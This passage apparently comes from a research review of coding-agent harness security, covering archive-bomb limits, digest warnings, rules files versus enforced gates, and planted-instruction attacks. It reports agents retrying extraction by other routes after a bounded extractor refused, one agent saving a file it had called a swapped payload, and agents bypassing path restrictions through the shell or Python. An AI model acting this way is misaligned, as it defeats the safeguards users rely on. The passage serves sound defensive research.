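| `unzip` | 0 of 50 | 512 MiB |
| `unzip` after a check of local headers | 30 of 50 | 512 MiB |
| `unzip` with a program watching disk use | 0 of 50 | 4.5 MiB |
| bsdtar | 20 of 50 | 16 MiB |
| Python `zipfile` | 45 of 50 | 8 MiB |
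| Bounded extractor | 50 of 50 | 4 MiB |

The disk watcher performed better than its score reflects, because it always stopped `unzip` within half a MiB of the limit. But it left behind a partly unpacked project, which an agent might mistake for a complete one. `zipfile` failed only on the archive whose declared size was accurate. The bounded extractor took 58 milliseconds on a harmless archive, compared with 6 milliseconds for `unzip`, but users would not notice the difference beside the time a model takes to respond.

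When the researchers offered agents a bounded extractor alongside the shell, agents called it in only 5 of 28 runs. In all 28, including those 5, they ran an ordinary extractor and broke the limit. When the researchers installed the bounded extractor in place of `unzip`, so that the usual command ran it, no run broke the limit.

That success was partly luck. After the bounded extractor refused the archive, agents in 15 of the 28 runs tried another way to extract it, nearly always with `zipfile`. `zipfile` stayed within the limit only because this archive declared a size smaller than its real one. If the archive had declared its true size, `zipfile` would have written the whole 8 MiB.

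Agents could still work with the bounded extractor. They extracted the project and ran its tests successfully in 25 of 28 runs with it and in 23 without it, a difference that could be chance. The tests evidently didn't need the oversized file, since agents passed them without extracting 8 MiB. If a task does need a large file, someone has to raise the limit for that archive. The extractor reports how much data it found, which helps the user decide whether to do so.

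In a later test, the researchers used the archive whose header fields all matched its twin's. This time they replaced Python's ZIP functions as well as `unzip`. Agents broke the limit in 1 of 28 runs, compared with all 28 when the harness relied on checking the local headers. The agents also extracted the harmless twin completely in every run.

The one breach came from a harness that ran the system's own `unzip` by its full path, bypassing the replacement. It had done this from its first call, before anything had refused the archive, so the agent wasn't trying to get around a refusal. Any program that runs `unzip` this way would still avoid the limit. A harness can prevent this by building the limit into its own tools and also setting a disk quota.

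A developer would need to fix two more weaknesses in the prototype. It counts each extraction separately, so two archives that are each under the limit can exceed it together. It also reads the limit from an environment variable, which the agent could change.

Hegelich and colleagues describe a similar extractor, ArchiveGuard, which ignores declared sizes and adds limits on the number of files and the compression ratio. Their evidence for it is weaker because they tested their defences on prepared tool calls instead of live agents and, for safety, left the bomb data out of two archive tests. At first, the full set of defences blocked 124 of 132 attacks and no harmless calls. It blocked all 132 after the researchers added five rules based on the attacks it had missed, so the later result is little evidence of how well it would block new attacks.

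### Model caution and enforced limits

Models that handled one kind of input safely in the Step-Zero study often handled another unsafely. Over three rounds, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Sol each broke the archive limit in 7 of 21 runs, while the other four models broke it in all 84 of theirs. Gemini inspected the archive without first extracting it in 20 of its 21 runs, but it also saved more mismatched files than any other model, in 11 of 21 runs without a digest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rejected the most files with a wrong digest, 11 of 14, but broke the archive limit in every run. With so few runs per model, these rankings could easily change.

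A warning from the download tool did not help much either. When the tool reported that a digest didn't match, agents still saved the wrong file in 1 of 28 runs, the same number as when they had to compute the digest themselves. In that run, the agent read the warning, confirmed it, described the file as a swapped payload, and saved it under the declared name as a reference copy.

Instructions can make models more careful. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in software projects, then asked six models to turn them into tools for an agent. The most cautious model refused only 7% of the projects. When the prompt told it to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69% but still accepted nearly a third.

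*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gives the strongest evidence in favour of written rules. It compared a rules file with an enforced gate across several boundaries. In tests of a blocked path, agents stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs, and the gate denied the only attempt to get past it. In another test, OpenCode found an access token and used it in all five runs without the rules file and in none with the file.

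Agents thus seem to respect a boundary much better when they know about it. Qin and colleagues never told their agents about the disk limit. A developer should state the rules even if the harness also enforces them, because an agent that knows a rule is less likely to waste time trying to get around it. But the blocked-path test had only 15 runs per condition, so even if no run crosses the boundary, the true rate of crossing could be as high as 20%. The rule also has to cover the agent's action, and few users would think to write one about the unpacked size of a ZIP file.

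Automatic approval mattered much more when an attacker could plant instructions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses, all running GLM-5.2, on coding projects with misleading steps planted in their documents and tools. Automatic approval raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%. It also raised the share of legitimate requirements that agents met from 77.1% to 95.4%, which gives developers an incentive to use it. In the runs without automatic approval, a second model reviewed the requests, and a tired human reviewer might have approved more of them.

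### Writes outside the workspace

Zhu and colleagues also tested settings that restrict the paths an agent can use. The planted instructions in these tasks led the agent to run helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted directories. Across the four harnesses where the researchers could switch the restriction on and off, it cut the attack success rate from 95.0% to 46.9%. Agents completed about as much legitimate work with the restriction on.

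The average hides a sharp split between harnesses.

| Harness | Successful attacks, restriction off | Restriction on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gptme | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Qwen Code | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

This is probably because the setting for Codex was its operating-system sandbox, which also restricts helper programs, while a rule that covers only the file tools does not. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar bypass in a test of permitted commands. Qwen Code blocked the agent from running a planted program directly, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the permitted list.

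*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) asked agents to write a marker file outside the workspace using the file tool, a shell command, a symbolic link and a path with `..`. In their ordinary modes, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt stopped these writes. With approvals bypassed, only the file tool of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, still checked the path, but its model reached the same location through the shell in all five runs.

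In that test the user had requested the write, and in HarnessSecurity-Bench the attacker's text was in documents and tool output. Neither experiment used a hostile entry name in an archive. Qin and colleagues measured disk use and overwritten files in their live runs, but they didn't test whether an entry name could place a file outside the workspace. Their results with `unzip` can't substitute for that test, because `unzip` removes `..` from names by default and would probably have kept the files inside the workspace. Extracting a TAR archive with a short Python script might have a different outcome, depending on the installed version of Python.
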